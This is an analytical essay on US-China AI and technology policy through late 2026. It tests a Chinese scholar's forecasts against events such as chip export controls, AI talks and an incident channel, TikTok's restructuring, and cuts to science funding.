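Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the Beijing visit, but they came about four months after it. In September 2026 Chinese and American teams discussed AI alongside their trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House summit a few days later, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted new curbs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

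It did produce a plan for a channel the two countries could use to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This is the closest the governments have come to Li's 2024 idea of reducing misjudgement through more information, though he had in mind routine dialogue rather than an emergency channel. It is unclear how far the channel exists in practice. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV that he understood it was already running. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public details of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

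Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he reported afterwards was that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On paper, this goes well beyond the Lima agreement, which was about nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

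Udinmwen also reports that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at the time. In January 2024 Li had warned that American restrictions would spoil the atmosphere for talks and lead to misunderstandings. The restrictions may well have made the talks slower and less substantive, but they didn't prevent an agreement on the incident channel.

Li has published little that shows his view of the Shenzhen understanding. China-US Focus lists ten articles by him from April 2023 to March 2026, and none is about military AI.

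## Trump's second term: export controls, technology firms and science, from 2025

A week before Trump returned to office, Li set out his expectations in *What Tech Policy Might Look Like Under Trump 2.0* (Li, 2025). In his view, US technology policy towards China had three aims in Trump's first term. The first was to replace "win-win cooperation" with strategic competition, so the administration tightened investment and export controls and warned universities and companies about Chinese spies. The second was to weaken leading Chinese companies such as Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance. The third was to make the United States and its allies less dependent on China, as in the Clean Network plan, which Japan and Australia largely supported and many European governments treated with caution.

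Li thought Biden had generally kept these policies but talked to Beijing more. Apart from the renewal of the science agreement, he considered Biden's greatest achievement to be an exchange of information on export controls, which had slowed the loss of trust "to some extent". This is a generous view of the exchange, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set up in August 2023 for the two governments to explain their rules. She insisted that it was not a place to negotiate them, and Biden tightened the chip rules less than two months later and again in December 2024.

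Most of Li's forecasts described a harsher version of Trump's first term, though he allowed for some easing.

| Li's forecast, January 2025 | Events to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wider export controls | Mixed: looser on some Nvidia chips, tighter on Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| Pressure on Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment | Officials drafted a measure, but trade talks with China got in the way |
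| A campaign against Chinese technology abroad | Mostly right, though much of it consists of promoting American technology |
| Little interest in dialogue | Wrong on AI, where Trump revived official talks |
| Harsher laws from Congress | Right on drug research and investment, wrong so far on chips |
| Easing for some products, such as TikTok | Right |
| Technology executives make policy more rational | Nvidia's chief executive softened chip policy; Li had named Musk and Marc Andreessen |

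### The H20, the H200 and rented chips

Li expected a trade war to lead to wider export controls, and at first it did. On 9 April 2025, the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, the Commerce Department restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with Biden's limits. The chip has too little computing power to be very useful for training large models, but its memory makes it well suited to running them.

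China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare earths, which threatened production lines around the world, and Washington began looking for concessions it could offer. In July it assured Nvidia that it would license the H20 after all. Officials then claimed for the first time that the ban had always been a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that lifting it was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there was no such exchange. The trade war had helped to create the ban, but it also led Washington to loosen it, because China had leverage that Li had left out of his forecast.

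In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, though not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Ten Chinese companies had American approval, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia hadn't sold them any H200s, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). The Chinese authorities had told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security, and they blocked the H200 too. Li forecast only what Washington would withhold and didn't consider that Beijing might refuse American chips.

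Other rules became stricter. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November the department turned to rented computing power, with a rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies and takes effect after 90 days. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, lists Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil as the countries the rule adds.

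The same department was also trying to increase chip sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran its export control bureau, had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In the week of the new rule, Bessent said Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, as Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports.

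Li had at least identified the right pressure point in Japan and the Netherlands. Rhodium Group found that by July 2025 American officials had drafted a measure to force both countries to match US limits on servicing chipmaking machines in China. But by then the administration was bargaining with Beijing. Another draft rule extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed organisation. The Commerce Department issued it in September, but Trump suspended it after meeting Xi in South Korea in October.

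### The American case for selling chips

Biden's approach, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze in place", fixed a limit on the chips China could buy so that the American lead would grow as chips improved. The Trump administration objects that once Huawei can match the limit, it will have China's huge market to itself and can use that strength to compete abroad. The alternative is a "sliding scale", under which American companies may sell better chips as Chinese ones improve. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Rhodium expected the controls on chipmaking equipment to stay, which would leave Huawei competing with Nvidia without the best tools.

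Some conservatives also defend the softer line as a "tactical détente" that buys time to strengthen military deterrence and reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* reports this argument but raises the question of how much technological advantage the United States will lose under this approach.

The dependence argument works only if Chinese companies buy American chips, and so far Beijing has kept them from doing so. Brookings gives several reasons. Chinese officials had seen Washington permit the H20, ban it and permit it again, and they expected the same to happen to the H200 if Chinese companies built good models with it. They also seem willing to accept somewhat weaker models for now to build a domestic chip industry. Rhodium had warned in July 2025 that Beijing's drive for self-reliance didn't fit the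 American plan.

The refusal also hurts China. Its models are still months behind the American frontier, and its AI companies want to buy more computing power. Some rent American chips in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. Brookings considers this marginal, and if so, the November rule will achieve little. If the renting matters as much as the Commerce Department thinks, the rule will end much of China's remaining dependence on American chips, which Lutnick wanted to deepen.

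### Competition in other countries

Li's forecast of another Clean Network has proved more accurate. In 2025, the Commerce Department issued guidance that Huawei's Ascend AI chips violated American export controls. An AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates was supposed to include security requirements that would shut out Chinese suppliers, according to Rhodium Group. By December 2026, the Shanghai news site The Paper was describing Pax Silica as a new model of diplomacy that combined technology and industry. In August 2026, the US communications regulator also barred new models of foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots from the American market, People's Daily reported.

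Li expected a campaign of exclusion, but promoting American AI has become at least as important. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits (annotated text in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). One of the three executive orders Trump signed alongside it aimed to spread American AI abroad, according to CSIS's *Experts React* (2025).

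In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai Cuihong describes Trump's second term as the third of three stages. In his first term, AI was only one technology among several, and under Biden, China's AI capability became the target. In Cai's account, Washington now wants the world to adopt American hardware, models, software and standards, and it makes policy with more discretion and deal-making.

Li and Cai both see a lot of continuity between the administrations but disagree about Biden. Li thought Biden had mostly maintained Trump's policies and added dialogue, while Cai describes a large escalation. The record supports Cai, since Trump had attempted nothing like the 2022 chip rules. The comparison is fair to Li's account of Biden, whose record was almost complete when Li wrote, but not to his forecast, because Cai had about nineteen months of Trump's second term to look back on.

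Li doesn't return to the question in the three later articles by him that China-US Focus lists up to March 2026, nor does he discuss Nvidia's chips, DeepSeek or the Action Plan in them. DeepSeek's R1 model, which startled American investors and officials, came out a week after his forecast. A research team at CICIR's technology institute did respond to the new policy in a May 2025 essay, arguing that the United States was spreading its own AI while suppressing China's influence over AI worldwide, according to the translation of CICIR (2025). It isn't clear from the essay whether Li agreed.

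The dispute has since extended to Chinese AI models. In February 2025, Trump said that DeepSeek was no threat to national security and that America could benefit from its innovation. Zhao Minghao, writing in Huanqiu, welcomed the remark but warned against too much optimism. According to Li Yan of CICIR, the administration threatened in July 2026 to sanction Chinese AI companies and restrict American developers' use of their open models, and nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to object.

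Cai said that by August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, a ban was still only under discussion. But Cai thought Washington could produce much the same result without announcing a ban, by putting model developers on the Entity List, stopping American companies from hosting their models, or making the models legally risky to use. Cai expected such pressure to raise Chinese developers' costs first and didn't assume it would make them stronger.

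### Congress and TikTok

Li expected Trump's team to join the hawks in Congress and pass measures that had stalled under Biden, including limits on Chinese companies' role in American drug research and on American technology investment in China. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 contained versions of both, making this Li's most precise correct prediction.

The White House and the hawks disagreed on chips. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. DW (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and other officials told the bill's sponsor it would have little practical effect. Nvidia lobbied hard against the bill. It spent almost $3.5 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $640,000 in all of 2024. Congress left the measure out of the defence act.

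The TikTok dispute went roughly as Li expected. He noticed that Trump had become friendlier to the app but doubted whether Trump could undo the forced sale. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law, and in January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent. The app survived, but its Chinese owner lost control of the American business, so the outcome is weak support for Li's hope of a "win-win technology industry ecosystem".

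### Musk's departure and Nvidia's influence

In his most optimistic forecast, Li thought that executives and investors close to Trump, such as Musk and Andreessen, understood the technology relationship with China well enough to make policy more rational and reduce misunderstandings.

In a July 2025 article for China-US Focus, Li explained Musk's falling-out with Trump by describing three conflicts between the technology elite and Trump's MAGA supporters. Musk's circle wanted a much smaller state, while MAGA wanted more money for the army and the border and opposed skilled immigration. The technology executives believed in free markets, while MAGA wanted protection for American trade and technology. The executives also lived very differently from the movement's religious conservatives. Li concluded that MAGA had gained influence and might push Trump towards extreme policies.

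Li mentioned neither China nor his January forecast in the article. But if the protectionists were winning, there was little reason to expect executives to moderate technology policy. USCNPM's *With Musk Out, the White House Belongs to the Hawks* explicitly drew that conclusion.

Chip policy moved the other way after Li's article came out on 4 July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that it would resume its applications to sell the H20. An executive with a large business to protect in China had softened US policy towards the country after all.

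This points to a problem with Li's original hope, because knowing a lot about technology doesn't make someone favour cooperation. Technology executives have no common position on China. According to Cai, Nvidia wants to restrict only the most advanced chips, while the AI developer Anthropic supports strict controls. Zhang Monan, a Chinese scholar of America and Europe, argued in April 2026 that Silicon Valley's political right was pushing for technological blockades against China.

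Musk's influence is harder to judge. Li expected him to return to "friendly neutrality", which seems about right. In September 2026 Musk and Huang sat on either side of Trump at a White House lunch, and both sat at the main table at Trump's state dinner for Xi, CCTV reported. The seating is not evidence that either man had influence over export controls. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, days before the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres.

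### Applied technology and basic science

In *How Trump Is Draining America's Scientific Vitality* (Li, 2025), published that November, Li turned from Trump's policy towards China to his effect on the United States. He argued that Trump favoured applied industrial technology because it brings quick returns, and undervalued the basic research on which American economic and military power rests. Li expected scientists to move to companies, which might help industry for a while, but he thought the country would lose its long-standing lead in basic science. He also expected funding cuts and restrictions on foreign students to drive other researchers abroad. In 2021 he had warned that American research spending would attract talent from around the world, but he now suggested that China might attract the scientists America was losing.

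Li blamed Trump's business instincts, but he also thought Trump saw research money as a subsidy for progressive causes, resented scientists such as Anthony Fauci for contradicting him during the pandemic, and relied on voters who distrusted experts. These motives are plausible, but Li presents "science is useless" as Trump's belief, in quotation marks, without giving a source.

His main statistic is also wrong as he states it. Li wrote that, according to *Nature*, 75 percent of US scientists were thinking of leaving the country. About 1,650 people completed the journal's online poll in March 2025, and roughly 1,200 of them said they were considering leaving. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, and worried scientists were probably more likely to do so. The poll shows that many researchers were unhappy, but not what share of American scientists wanted to leave, let alone how many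 would.

Li calls Robert Kennedy Jr. the "new NIH director". Kennedy is the health secretary and oversees the National Institutes of Health, which Jay Bhattacharya directs. The mistake is surprising for a specialist on the United States, and it understates Kennedy's power.

Congress also limited the damage to research budgets. Trump requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2026, less than half its previous funding, and in January 2026 Congress approved $8.75 billion. Li could not have known the final figure in November, but a president's request had also been a poor predictor of congressional spending in 2021, when he predicted a research boom. Cancelled grants and visa restrictions can still drive people away when the total budget holds up, so a weaker version of his argument still stands.

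The United States has plenty of money for applied work. Cai cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment there was about 23 times China's in 2025, though this excludes Chinese government funds. Li's argument is about what happens after such investment has used up the results of earlier basic research, and a year is too short to test it.

### Strategic uncertainty

Li's next article, *Trump Sees Power Balance His Way* (Li, 2026), from March 2026, is about foreign policy in general. It responds to the administration's new National Security Strategy, which called for a balance of power in which no single rival dominates an important region. Li objected that Trump claimed the Americas as an exclusive American sphere and sought balance only elsewhere. Li also argued that Trump relied too much on military force and arms sales, and built none of the rules and crisis arrangements that make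 a balance last. Li wrote that a sound balance of power manages uncertainty, while Trump's approach "actively manufactures uncertainty".

He gave no examples from technology, but there are good ones in chip policy. If Brookings is right about Beijing's motives, the reversals over the H20 helped persuade China not to rely on the H200, so American unpredictability cost American companies sales that their government had approved. Tariffs are unpredictable too. *U.S. Probe on China's Chips Exposes Double Standard* (Liang and Hu, 2026) reports that Washington has announced additional tariffs on Chinese semiconductors from June 2027 but promised only a month's notice of the rates.

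Li's complaint about missing crisis arrangements has aged less well. Six months after the article, Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel.
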